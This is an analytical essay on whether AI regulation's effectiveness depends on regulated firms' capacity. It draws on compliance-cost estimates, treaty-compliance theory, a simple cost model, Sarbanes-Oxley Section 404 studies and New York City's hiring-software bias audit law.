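# Whether AI governance effectiveness depends on the capacity of the actors regulated

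## The question, and how it can be tested

AI governance consists of the laws, standards and voluntary commitments that governments and other organisations use to try to limit harm from artificial intelligence. Most of it has to be carried out by the organisations it governs. A company with a legal duty, for example, needs money, staff, data and technical skill to fulfil it. It is an open question how much the results depend on these resources and how much on the content and enforcement of the duty.

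Suppose a rule requires every developer of AI software to assess the risks of its product each year and file the results with a regulator. One developer has a compliance department, whose lawyers and engineers already do similar work under privacy law, while another has fifteen employees and no lawyer. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that a small firm in that position either pays outside consultants or builds the skill from scratch. Consultants are expensive, and building the skill is slow. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls uniform duties of this sort regressive, meaning that they burden small firms more than large ones relative to their size.

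The main reason is the fixed cost of compliance, which is the same for a small actor as for a large one. *Why Compliance Costs of AI Commercialization May Be Holding Start-Ups Back*, a Kennedy School Review article on the driverless-vehicle start-up PerceptIn, simulates the effect of this cost. When it triples, the start-up's operating margin falls from 13% to −7%, while a technology giant's margin dips only slightly. The figures imply that the fixed cost began at about a tenth of the start-up's revenue. PerceptIn budgeted 10,000 dollars and 20 person-days for the regulatory side of one European pilot, but the work took 200,000 dollars and 400 person-days. The article covers only one firm and is written from experience inside it, but a twentyfold error suggests that a small developer may not know what a rule will cost it.

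If the second developer then fails to file, or files something worthless, the cause could be the developer's lack of means or the way the rule was written. The first would call for money and training, and the second for redrafting the rule.

### What licences, audits and reports require

A licence is a permission that a developer must hold before it acts. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) describes the general form, approval regulation, in which a government clears a product before anyone develops or sells it. The developer must first make a safety case, an argument with evidence that the system is safe enough. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a compute licensing scheme in which only developers who submit to oversight may train a model above a set amount of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The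 usual threshold is 10^26 operations, or FLOP. Access to the newest chips could also depend on taking part in the scheme. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a check built into the chip, where a very large training run would need a cryptographic licence that an authority issues after an audit and can later decline to renew.

Such a licence requires a great deal of skill and some patience, but the threshold already limits the requirement largely to wealthy companies. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) reports that a training run of 10^26 operations cost roughly 100 million dollars when researchers proposed that threshold in 2023. Any company that can spend that much on one model can also afford lawyers. As computing gets cheaper each year, the threshold becomes a less reliable indicator of wealth, which is why some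 bills add a threshold in dollars. The United States had an informal release licence in mid-2026. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI limited a new model to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the administration later approved a broad launch.

Audit duties require the developer to give outsiders access. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, define an audit of a leading AI company as rigorous verification by a third party with deep, secure access to non-public information. That access may include the inside of the company's models, its training processes, its allocation of computing power, its governance records and interviews with its staff. They grade audits on four levels of assurance. At the lowest, the auditor relies heavily on what the company supplies, and at the highest, the auditor can rule out serious deception.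 The upper two levels are not yet feasible for anyone, so both developers and auditors lack the capacity for them.

How much access an auditor needs depends on what the auditor is testing. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to do an auditor's work, and varied the networks' size, their view of the audited model's internals and the number of queries they could send it. For estimating the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people, more queries and a larger auditing network helped more than a view of the internals. For detecting a developer who answers a query with the model's output for a different input, access to the internals was decisive. For detecting lies by language models, access to one internal layer gave most of the benefit. The first two tests used small models that the researchers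 built themselves, so the trade-offs may not be the same for commercial systems. Still, a duty to submit to an audit can mean answering queries through an ordinary interface, which almost any developer can arrange, or exposing trade secrets and users' private data, which even rich companies resist.

Under a reporting duty, a developer may go ahead but must tell a regulator or the public what it is doing. A 2026 draft US federal law, summarised in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, is typical. Large developers would publish a safety framework explaining how they test for and address catastrophic risks, and would review it at least once a year. Developers would also publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, covering its intended uses, restrictions and risk assessments. The framework requirement is an example of management-based regulation, which makes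 each company write and follow its own plan for controlling a risk.

Reports look cheap, but their cost depends on who writes them. *How much might AI legislation cost in the U.S.?* compares some official estimates. Economists working for California estimated that a privacy risk assessment takes 120 hours in the first year, which costs 6,768 dollars at in-house wages. Consultants would charge 17,760 dollars for the same hours, so a firm without in-house specialists would pay 2.6 times as much. For quarterly reports from the largest AI developers, a US federal agency estimated 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies, or about 333 hours each. Trade associations called that far too low, and estimates of this kind have a poor record. But at California's in-house wage, 333 hours cost about 19,000 dollars, and even fifty times that amount would be about 1% of the cost of a 100-million-dollar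 training run.

O'Keefe and Frazier separate the administrative costs of compliance, such as producing and processing documents, from substantive costs, such as re-engineering a product to meet a standard. A company can write a report in a few weeks and still lack the skill to run the safety tests the report is supposed to describe.

### Capacity, willingness and design

Capacity is the money, staff, data, technical skill and organisation that an actor can put into following a rule. Willingness is how far the actor wants to follow it, given what it gains and loses by doing so. The fifteen-person developer may lack capacity, while a wealthy company that keeps auditors away from its model to protect trade secrets lacks willingness. In both cases, an outsider sees only that no audit took place.

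Institutional design covers whom a rule applies to, what it requires, who checks compliance, what the penalty is and what help the regulated actors get. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) treats deciding which entities must meet which obligations as the basic design problem, and thresholds as the common answer. Discussions of enforcement often leave out help. The European Union's AI Act gives small firms priority in supervised test environments and provides for standard templates, as *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights, Is It Innovation at All?* (2025) describes. Regulator capacity means the staff, powers and skill of the enforcing body. It is separate from the capacity of the regulated actors, because a company that is able to comply may still ignore a regulator with too few inspectors.

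Compliance means doing what a rule says, while effectiveness means reducing the harm the rule was meant to reduce. Actors can comply fully with a rule that fails to reduce that harm. The parties to the international whaling convention kept to its commission's catch quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) gives this example in a footnote. The work, which is about treaties, started a very similar debate about states rather than companies.

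### The argument over treaties

Chayes and Chayes assume that states generally tend to keep their treaties, though they admit nobody can prove this. Governments negotiate agreements that suit them, officials follow established rules by routine, and most feel some obligation to honour a signature. Chayes and Chayes therefore see deliberate breach as the exception, and think violations more often result from unclear wording, limited capacity, and the time that large social and economic changes take.

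In their account, the capacity a state needs depends on what the rule requires. A ban on the state's own conduct needs little, so any state, however poor, can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. A positive duty may need a lot. To meet a treaty requirement to cut sulphur dioxide by 30%, for example, a state has to pass laws, write regulations and enforce them on power stations and drivers, because governments emit little of the gas themselves. That takes scientists, administrators and money. This account leads to mild remedies, such as technical and financial help, clearer rules and better ways to settle disputes.

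Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance with treaties is high but argue that this proves little, because states choose which treaties to sign and mostly sign ones that require little change. They propose testing for "depth of cooperation", the distance between what a treaty requires and what the state would have done without it. They give the analogy of a school orchestra that makes no more mistakes after its rehearsal budget is cut. A board member concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestra has switched to easier music.

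They support this with a model of two states that both have tariffs of 100%. Each gains if both cut, but each gains more in the short run by cheating. As the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. Retaliation for two periods is enough to sustain a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5%, but beyond a cut of about 37%, even permanent retaliation is not enough. High compliance with little enforcement is therefore what we should expect if the treaties are shallow.

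Two of their cases bear directly on capacity. In the first, members of international fisheries commissions broke their catch agreements for a long time, and the main offenders were often developed states that could have monitored their fleets but saw no interest in doing so. The second is oil pollution from tankers. From 1954 to 1978, international rules limited discharges at sea, but tankers discharged three to thirty times the legal limit. In 1978 the regulators instead required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks, and allowed ports to detain or turn away ships without the right certificate, at a cost to the operator of about $20,000 a day. Compliance became almost perfect, although the tanks were expensive and reduced cargo space.

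The tanker case is good evidence that design matters, since the industry was the same before and after. It does not show which design change was responsible, because the new duty was both easier to inspect and backed by a heavier penalty. Downs and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of depth is crude, and that shifts in technology, prices and ideas have done more for compliance than dispute settlement and enforcement together.

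The two camps also disagree less than it seems. One explains why states break the treaties they have, and the other why they have those treaties. Capacity enters the second question as well. Chayes and Chayes note that a treaty which aims at universal membership often starts with light duties so that states with few resources can join. A shallow rule may then be a sign of weak members, and good compliance with it would hide the lack of capacity instead of disproving it. (A rule whose form depends in this way on the conditions it works in is an endogenous institution.)

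### A simple model of the choice to comply

A little arithmetic separates the explanations. Let C be the cost of compliance, a the chance that an actor who tries to comply succeeds, p the chance that the regulator catches a breach, and S what detection costs the actor in fines, lost business or closure. An actor who does not try expects to lose p × S. An actor who tries pays C for certain, and still expects to lose (1 − a) × p × S, because the attempt may fail. Trying is the cheaper course when

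C ≤ a × p × S.

A firm's capacity affects both a and C, the latter because a firm with its own specialists pays less for the same work. Design affects all four terms, and regulator capacity mainly affects p. Willingness is the result of the comparison. The firms and figures below are invented, with money in millions of dollars.

| Case | C | a | p | S | a × p × S | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
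| Large firm | 1 | 0.95 | 0.2 | 20 | 3.8 | Tries |
| Small firm | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.18 | Does not try |
| Small firm, more inspections | 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.72 | Does not try |
| Small firm, with templates | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.18 | Tries, fails 40% of the time |
| Rich firm, fine only | 1 | 0.95 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.19 | Does not try |

The small firm cannot afford to comply at full cost. Its *S* is low because a firm worth 1.5 million dollars cannot lose more than that, and for the same reason inspections do not lead it to comply. Even if the regulator caught every breach, the right-hand side would reach only 0.9. Templates that cut the cost to 100,000 dollars are enough to make the firm try, but it still cannot reliably do the work. Training or outside engineers might help with that by raising *a*.

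The rich firm could easily comply but will not. Its only penalty if caught is a fine of 1 million dollars, which is no more than the cost of compliance, so more inspectors would not make it comply. At the existing rate of detection, the fine would have to exceed about 5.3 million dollars to do so.

The model leaves out the sense of obligation that Chayes and Chayes stress, which leads some firms to comply even at a loss. It also treats C as fixed, although AI may lower it. O'Keefe and Frazier expect AI systems to take over much of the computer-based work of compliance, including safety tests, reports and correspondence with regulators, and they suggest laws that take effect only once that has happened. Automation would help small firms most if it also raised their chance of getting the work right.

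The weakest simplification may be p, because a firm acts on what it believes about enforcement and learns from experience. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (Lukyanov, 2025) models a firm that does not know whether its inspector can audit regularly or permanently lacks the means. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an able inspector audits in half of all periods and a constrained one in a tenth, and that the firm at first thinks the two equally likely. It then puts the chance of an audit at 30%. After three periods without one, it puts the chance that the inspector is constrained at about 85%, and the chance of an audit at only 16%. Under the paper's conditions, a long enough silence leads the firm to violate, even if the inspector is able and trying as hard as possible. This theorem shows why a regulator's effort cannot always replace a reputation for capacity, but it concerns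 a stylised game and does not show how often this happens.

### What each view predicts

If capacity determines compliance, the gap in compliance between rich and poor actors should persist from one regulatory design to the next. Licences, audits and reports would all work on the rich developer and fail on the poor one, and only a change in the developers' own means would close the gap. If design determines compliance, the gap should change when the rule changes and the actors stay the same, as compliance did among the tanker owners. Capacity and design may also interact, so that a given design works only above some level of capacity. Heavier fines would then improve the conduct only of firms above that level.

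The invented firms behave in the third way. Under the original rule, the large firm complies 95% of the time and the small one never does, a gap of 95 percentage points. More inspections do not change the gap. Templates reduce it to 35 points, and the remainder reflects the difference in skill. The level of compliance also matters, because the gap can close when compliance falls. If the only sanction were a $1 million fine, neither firm would try to comply, and the gap would be zero.

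Real cases rarely allow such a clean comparison, mainly because of the selection effect, in which the actors under a rule already differ from those outside it. Suppose that large firms comply with any rule 90% of the time and small firms 30%, regardless of how the rule is designed. One country covers only its ten large firms and reports 90% compliance. Another covers ten large firms and ninety small ones, and reports 36%. The first law looks far better, even though the example assumes that design has no effect on compliance. Compute thresholds create this pattern deliberately, because they select companies that can bear the cost. Voluntary commitments may also create it if the companies that sign already do what the text requires.

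Selection can also occur after a rule takes effect. Firms that cannot afford to comply may leave the market, which raises the measured compliance rate among those that remain. In some cases, outsiders cannot tell whether a firm that discloses nothing is breaking the rule or is not covered by it, a condition called null compliance. They then have no compliance rate to compare.

The best evidence comes from comparing the same actors before and after a rule changes, provided that little else changed at the time. The next best comes from comparing actors just above and just below a threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* mentions a US record-keeping duty that exempts businesses with less than $500,000 in yearly revenue, and a business with $490,000 is probably much like one with $510,000. That comparison fails if owners hold revenue down to stay exempt, and it provides little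 evidence about firms far from the threshold, where capacity differs most.

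## Sarbanes-Oxley: control audits at large and small listed companies

Section 404 of the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires control audits only for companies above a certain size, and economists have studied companies on both sides of that threshold for two decades. Congress passed the act in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron, WorldCom and other companies. Section 404 covers internal controls over financial reporting, which are the routines that keep errors and fraud out of a company's accounts, such as having one employee approve payments and another record them. Section 404(a) requires managers to assess these controls every year and publish the result. Section 404(b) requires the company's outside auditor to test the controls and give its own opinion. *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), explains that the auditor must therefore test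 controls that an ordinary audit of the accounts would not test.

The auditor's part of Section 404 applies only to companies above a certain size. In 2002 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, set shorter filing deadlines for companies with a public float of $75 million or more, and it later used the same threshold for this requirement. Public float is the market value of the shares that outsiders hold, so it excludes the stakes of directors and controlling shareholders.

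Companies above the line began to comply at the end of 2004. The SEC told those below it to start in 2005, then postponed the date four times, to December 2007. Their managers had to assess controls from that date, but the SEC kept delaying the auditor's part until Congress permanently exempted these companies from it in 2010. The SEC's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026) recounts what followed. In 2011 SEC staff studied companies with a float of $75 million to $250 million and advised against exempting them too. In 2012 Congress exempted most newly listed companies for up to five years. In 2020 the SEC exempted companies with less than $100 million in yearly revenue, provided that their float was below $700 million. Managers at all the exempt companies must still assess controls.

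### What the audit costs a small company

RAND's *Do Benefits of Sarbanes-Oxley Justify the Costs?* reproduces official figures for median audit fees as a percentage of revenue, from just before and just after the duty took effect.

| Market value ($ million) | 2003 | 2004, with control report | Rise (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–75 | 0.64 | 1.14 | 0.50 |
| 75–250 | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.27 |
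| 250–500 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| 500–700 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 700–1,000 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| Over 1,000 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.06 |

In 2004 the smallest companies with control reports spent almost nine times as large a share of revenue on audit fees as the largest. The ratio was about the same in 2003, because every audit has a large fixed cost, so Section 404 did not widen the relative gap. Fees as a share of revenue were roughly four-fifths higher in 2004 for both groups, which added 0.5% of revenue for the smallest companies and 0.06% for the largest. Fees also rose, to 0.79% of revenue, at the smallest companies that filed no control report, so the reporting requirement probably explains only part of the increase. These comparisons are rough because the figures for the two years cover different companies.

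The cost later fell. GAO examined 98 companies that lost their exemption between 2019 and 2023 and found that the median audit fee rose by $219,000, or 13%, in the year of the change. That increase is about 0.2% of revenue for a company with $100 million in revenue. An earlier study cited by GAO found that fees rose by more than 50% at companies that became subject to the control audit requirement between 2004 and 2007, compared with about 8% at companies already subject to it. Fees are only part of the cost. One exempt biotechnology company told GAO that losing its exemption would double its audit fee to $1 million and add $400,000 in internal costs.

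Part of the decline came from a rule change in 2007, when the board that oversees US auditors replaced its first standard for control audits with one that dropped procedures the board thought unnecessary. SEC staff found a statistically significant fall in compliance costs afterwards. But Mithu Dey and Sullivan (2012) found in *Was Dodd‐Frank justified in granting internal control audit exemption to small firms?* that small companies still paid proportionately more under the new standard.

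### Companies just above and just below the line

*The Effect of SOX Section 404* (Iliev, 2010) used the delay as a natural experiment, which avoided much of the selection effect that would come from comparing all audited companies with all exempt ones. In 2004, a company with a float of $80 million had to comply and one with $70 million did not, although the two were otherwise similar.

Companies on either side of the $75 million line still differ in size, and fees rise with size under any rule. The method therefore fits a curve of fees against float and tests for a jump at $75 million. Suppose that fees average $300,000 at a float of $70 million and $630,000 at $80 million, and that on each side of the line they rise by $3,000 per extra million of float. Size then accounts for $30,000 of the gap, and the rule accounts for the other $300,000. The same procedure works for reported profits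 or share prices.

In 2004, American companies below the size threshold did not have to comply with either part of Section 404, so a jump in outcomes at that threshold reflects the combined effect of the managers' assessment and the audit. Foreign companies listed in the United States had a different threshold, $700 million, below which they could delay only the auditor's part. Iliev also used this second threshold, which helps to separate the two effects.

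In an early draft from 2007, Iliev reported that audit fees doubled at small companies in their first year under Section 404. The published study found that Section 404 led companies to report earnings more conservatively, as Congress had intended, but that compliance on balance reduced the market value of small firms. It appears that the requirement changed how small companies kept their accounts, and that their shareholders thought the costs outweighed the benefits.

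The fall in value could also reflect investors learning from the audits that companies had weak controls, which would not be a cost of the audits themselves. Investors' reactions to the delays are harder to explain this way. Iliev and another researcher both found that share prices of companies below the line rose unusually when the SEC announced extensions. Those announcements contained no news about any particular company's controls, so the rise suggests that investors expected the duty itself to cost more than it was worth to them.

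The comparison has limits even for companies close to the line. *Unexpected Consequences*, a study of the exempt companies below it, found that the new duties strained audit firms, which then allocated their staff in ways that hurt exempt clients. If exempt companies also suffered, the gap between the two groups understates the rule's total cost. A more serious problem is that companies could influence which side of the line they were on.

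### Staying small to avoid the audit

A company's float is its share price multiplied by the number of shares that outsiders hold. The SEC measured it on a single day, the last business day of the second fiscal quarter, so managers who wanted to stay exempt could hold down the price, the number of shares held by outsiders, or both.

Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2009), in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, tested whether companies kept their float below $75 million to stay exempt. They compared exempt companies with companies of similar size that had already passed that threshold. The second group had little reason to keep their float below $75 million, because until December 2005 a company could leave the stricter category only if its revenue and float both stayed below $25 million for two years. The researchers then checked whether the gap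 between the groups had changed since 1999–2001, before the act existed. This removes any constant difference between smaller and slightly larger companies.

The 2008 draft of the study covers 6,946 company-years. After the act, exempt companies became 8.5 percentage points more likely to be below the exemption threshold a year later, relative to the comparison group. Those with a float of at least $45 million, which were most at risk of crossing the threshold, cut investment by 3.3% of total assets relative to smaller exempt companies. They also reduced the number of shares held by outsiders by about 4% and became more likely to pay cash to shareholders. There was no clear change in how often exempt companies issued new shares.

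Exempt companies timed some of this behaviour to the measurement day. In the quarter ending that day, they became 5.4 percentage points less likely to report a year-on-year rise in earnings, and their earnings rebounded the next quarter. Bad news as a share of all their good and bad news also rose by 29 percentage points in the measurement quarter, though this estimate comes from only 175 company-quarters. The investment result matters more for judging the exemption, because a company that forgoes a factory to avoid an audit loses what the factory would have produced, while delayed earnings mostly mislead investors for a few months.

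Gao and colleagues could not tell why managers did this. The managers may have wanted to spare shareholders a wasteful expense, in which case the exemption helps companies with little capacity. Or they may have wanted to keep auditors away from decisions that benefited the managers themselves, in which case it protects companies that are unwilling to be checked.

The choice of measure affects how easily a company can stay exempt. A revenue threshold, such as the $500 million one in some US state laws on AI, is harder to avoid with one quarter's bad news than a public float threshold. Public float is also hard for outsiders to verify, because the company decides which shareholders count as insiders. Ideagen's *The Float You Can't Check*, a blog post from a software vendor, reports that companies exclude a median of about 38% of their market value as insider holdings, and that no audit procedure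 covers the share count.

This behaviour weakens comparisons between companies just below and just above the size threshold, because some of those below chose to be there and may have worse prospects or more to hide. One remedy is to sort companies by their size before anyone knew of the rule, although older figures are worse at predicting which companies it later covered.

### What the exemption saved and what it hid

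Ge, Koester and McVay (2017), in *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption*, estimated both the savings and the costs of the exemption in dollars. They compared audit fee growth at exempt and non-exempt companies and estimated total savings of $388 million from 2007 to 2014. The costs came from exempt companies whose managers reported that controls were effective when they were not. Because these companies did not fix the weaknesses, their operating performance was $719 million lower in total. Their market value also fell later than it would have if they had disclosed the weaknesses, and this delayed decline was an estimated $935 million.

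Adding the last two figures together would be wrong, because a delayed fall in share prices mostly moves money from people who bought at the inflated price to people who sold, while the lost performance is a loss to the companies themselves. Counting only the lost performance, the exemption still cost about 1.9 times what it saved. This estimate is uncertain, because researchers have to infer which of the companies that reported no problems had bad controls, and those companies may perform badly for other reasons. The saving also went to every exempt company, while the losses fell on the shareholders of a smaller group, who did not know their companies had bad controls.

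The two studies cover different years, which could explain why this result seems to contradict Iliev's. Iliev measured the first year of compliance, when companies and auditors were new to the work and the old auditing standard was in force. Ge and colleagues start in 2007, when a cheaper standard replaced it. Audits that were not worth their price at a small company in 2004 could have become worth it by 2010.

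That conclusion holds only if the audit works at small companies, and some evidence suggests that it added little. *Is SOX 404(A) management internal control reporting an effective alternative to SOX 404(b)* examined companies worth less than $150 million. Once companies exempt from the audit had to assess their own controls, their likelihood of a material misstatement fell by more than it did at small audited companies. Self-assessment may therefore provide much of the benefit at a lower cost. But the audited companies had started three years earlier and may already have made their largest improvements, so comparing changes after 2007 favours the exempt companies.

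Evidence from restatements, which are corrections to published accounts, is mixed. According to SEC figures in the GAO report, 2.5% of exempt small companies made a material restatement in an average year between 2014 and 2016, compared with 2.7% of the mid-sized companies that had the audit. The rate was 4% among newly listed companies, which were also exempt, but they may make more mistakes because they are younger. Restatement rates are also hard to interpret, because an auditor who finds errors causes restatements, while a company without such an auditor may never discover its errors.

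Auditors also miss many control problems. In one study in GAO's review, only 34% of audited companies that later had to restate their accounts had received an adverse opinion on their controls during the period of the misstatement or the year before. The rest had received a favourable one. An audit that catches a third of serious problems may still be worth having, especially if it also makes managers more careful.

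Iliev's finding on cautious earnings is the best evidence that Section 404 improved accounts at small companies, but the studies of self-assessment do not settle how much of the improvement came from the auditor. In *SOX after Ten Years*, a review of the act as a whole, Coates and Srinivasan conclude that the quality of financial reporting seems to have risen, but that research on the cause is weak and the net effect on welfare is unknown.

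### When an exemption makes sense

Bradford's *Does Size Matter?* sets out the general economic case for exempting small firms from regulation. Much of the cost of regulation is fixed, while its benefits tend to grow with the size of the firm. Suppose an audit costs every company $200,000 a year and prevents annual losses equal to 0.1% of the company's float. The audit is then worth its cost only at companies with a float above $200 million, so exempting smaller ones saves more than it loses.

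The assumption that the audit's benefit is proportional to company size is weak. Auditors, investors and academics told GAO that small exempt companies tend to have less developed control systems. If the audit prevented losses of 0.4% at such companies, it would be worth its cost at those with a float above only $50 million. A lack of capacity makes the audit more expensive relative to revenue, but it can also make the audit more valuable.

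An exemption from control audits can leave some protection in place. Small companies must still assess their own controls, which costs less than an audit, and new companies get a fixed period to prepare for the audit. Disclosure can also help. GAO's *Internal Controls* (2013) recommended that the SEC consider requiring companies to disclose whether they had obtained an auditor's opinion on their controls, and the SEC's 2020 rule added a box for this to the cover of the annual report. An exempt company with good controls can now pay for an audit and show investors that it did.

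The exemption may soon become much wider. In May 2026 the SEC proposed to require the auditor's opinion only from companies that have a float of at least $2 billion and have been filing reports for at least five years. Float would be averaged over ten trading days, and a company would change category only after two consecutive years on the other side of the threshold, which would make last-minute manipulation harder. The SEC's *Enhancing the Public Company Reporting Framework* (2026) estimates that 80.8% of public companies, with 6.5% of total float, would fall outside this group. As of October 2026, according to Mondaq's *SEC's Filer Status Proposal*, the rule was not final and commenters disagreed about the wider exemption.

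The SEC argues that its dollar thresholds now cover a larger share of companies than they originally did. When it created the top category in 2005, with a threshold of $700 million, the category held about 18% of companies. The SEC never raised the threshold, and by 2024 the category held 35.4%. Georgiev (2026), a law professor who opposes the proposal in its current form, objects that it would make a temporary concession for new companies the permanent default for most of the market. The fixed-cost argument is also much weaker for a company with a float of $1.9 billion. GAO's median fee increase of $219,000 is about 0.01% of that float, and even ten times that amount would be little more than 0.1%.

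## New York City's bias audit law for hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of software that employers use to hire or promote people, but only if they give the software enough weight in those decisions. Outsiders can rarely see how much weight an employer gives it, unlike company size, which mainly determines whether a listed US company needs a control audit. The city council passed the law in 2021, and the city has enforced it since July 2023. It was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024).

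The law covers automated employment decision tools, programs that use machine learning or similar methods to score, rank or classify candidates. An employer or employment agency may use one only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The penalty is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. A violation lasting a full year would cost $547,500 at the higher rate, but the text does not specify whether a violation means one tool, one job advertisement or one applicant.

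### What the auditor calculates

The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two. Suppose 200 men and 150 women apply for a job, and the tool advances 80 men and 45 women. The selection rates are 40% and 30%. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest group's rate, so the ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75.

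US agencies that enforce discrimination law use the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb under which a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The tool in the example would have had to advance 48 women to reach 0.8. Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer may keep using a tool with a ratio of 0.3 as long as it posts the figure, although it may still face a case under other laws.

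Many tools produce scores instead of decisions. For these, the auditor counts how many people in each group score above the median of all candidates. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, object that employers set their own cut-offs, which may be far from the median. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the impact ratio is 1, which indicates parity. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 candidates, 16 men and 4 women, the ratio at that cut-off is 0.25.

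### Who decides whether the law applies

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the city agency that enforces the law, also wrote its detailed rules. Under these rules, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a human's. A recruiter who gives equal weight to a software score, a CV and a telephone interview is therefore outside the law. Whether an employer needs an audit depends partly on how it uses the software.

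Employers decide for themselves whether a tool "substantially assists" a hiring decision and so falls under the law, and job seekers have no formal way to challenge that judgement. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) reviews the 46 public comments from the last round of rule-making. Civil society groups often asked the agency to drop the criterion because employers could use it to declare themselves exempt. Industry commenters wanted to keep it, and the agency kept it. People familiar with the drafting told the researchers that software vendors and large employers had lobbied for a weaker definition.

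*New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes*, an article by the law firm Fisher Phillips, explains that employers can legitimately conclude that the law doesn't apply to them as long as human managers play the predominant role in hiring. Greater capacity may therefore lead to fewer audits, since an employer with good lawyers is better able to arrange its hiring to fall outside the law.

### Eighteen audit reports from 391 employers

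In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students act as job seekers and search the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. After verifying the results and writing to the employers, the researchers counted 18 audit reports (5%) and 13 notices (3%). Only 11 employers had published both. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit report.

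The sample came from employers that had recently hired Cornell graduates and from the 100 top-ranked providers of internships, so it probably contains few restaurants or small shops. The researchers also added employers that a pilot search had already found posting audits, so the 5% figure is probably too high even for the kinds of employers sampled.

It also cannot be turned into a rate of non-compliance, because nobody has a list of which employers use which tools. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", meaning silence that outsiders cannot interpret. They list seven possible reasons for an employer's silence. The right-hand columns below add what each would mean.

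| Situation of the silent employer | Breach? | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Uses no such tool | No | Nothing to comply with |
| Uses a tool but does not know of the law | Yes, if the law covers the tool | Capacity |
| Uses a tool and has decided that the law does not cover it | Only if the decision is wrong | Design |
| Accepts that the law applies but is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it uses the tool meanwhile | Capacity |
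| Has an audit but keeps it private to limit legal risk | Yes | Willingness |
| Has an audit and sends its notices by email or post | Not as regards the notice | Limits of the search |
| Has posted the documents where few people would find them | Possibly, since posting must be conspicuous | Willingness, or limits of the search |

The researchers also surveyed the employers. Of the 26 that completed the survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them, two supplied an audit, and one had stopped using such tools for its New York jobs while keeping them elsewhere. But the 26 were less than 7% of those contacted, and "does not apply" could mean either that an employer used no such software or that it gave its software slightly less weight than an interview.

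Wright and colleagues do not report how large or rich the employers were, or compare those that posted audits with those that did not. The closest evidence comes from Gerchick and colleagues, who searched for more than a year and found audits for about ten (2%) of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. Pfizer and JetBlue were among those that posted. Lack of money cannot explain why the other 490 or so published nothing.

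Very large companies may still have been more likely than small ones to post audits. The search found audits on the websites of only 31 organisations, including some vendors. Perhaps a third of the 31 were Fortune 500 companies, although the city has many thousands of employers. Large companies may have been more likely to post because they have greater capacity, or because they receive more applications and so have more use for the software the law covers.

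### The employer has the duty, and the vendor has the data

Most employers that use these tools lease them from vendors. The city made employers alone responsible for complying, mainly because it has no power over vendors based elsewhere. An employer must therefore commission an audit of a model it did not build, often with data it does not hold. Cen and Alur (2024) note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rules leave the auditor to work out how to get access to the algorithm and what evidence to collect. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) adds that such laws do not make clear whether an audit must cover the whole system or only its components, which lets employers define the audit narrowly.

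Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other practitioners between July 2023 and January 2024. The audit calculation was simple, but getting the data was often hard, and one auditor described the vendor as the only adversary in the process. Vendors worried about trade secrets and sensitive information, and their non-disclosure agreements with employers sometimes blocked access.

Some employers also lacked data on their candidates' sex or ethnicity. One auditor had clients who did not record it and wrongly believed that this made bias impossible. Another client filled the gap by assuming that half of its applicants were women, because about half of the population is.

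An employer can therefore buy only part of the capacity it needs. Its chance of success, *a* in the simple model of compliance, also depends on its vendor, which has no duty under the law. A large customer may have more influence over its vendor than a small one, but the interviews do not test this.

A cooperative vendor can also make compliance cheaper. The rules allow an audit to pool data from several employers that use the same tool, which spreads the fixed cost. But readers often cannot tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) recommends measuring adverse impact for each position and acknowledges that this may contradict the city's guidance on pooled data.

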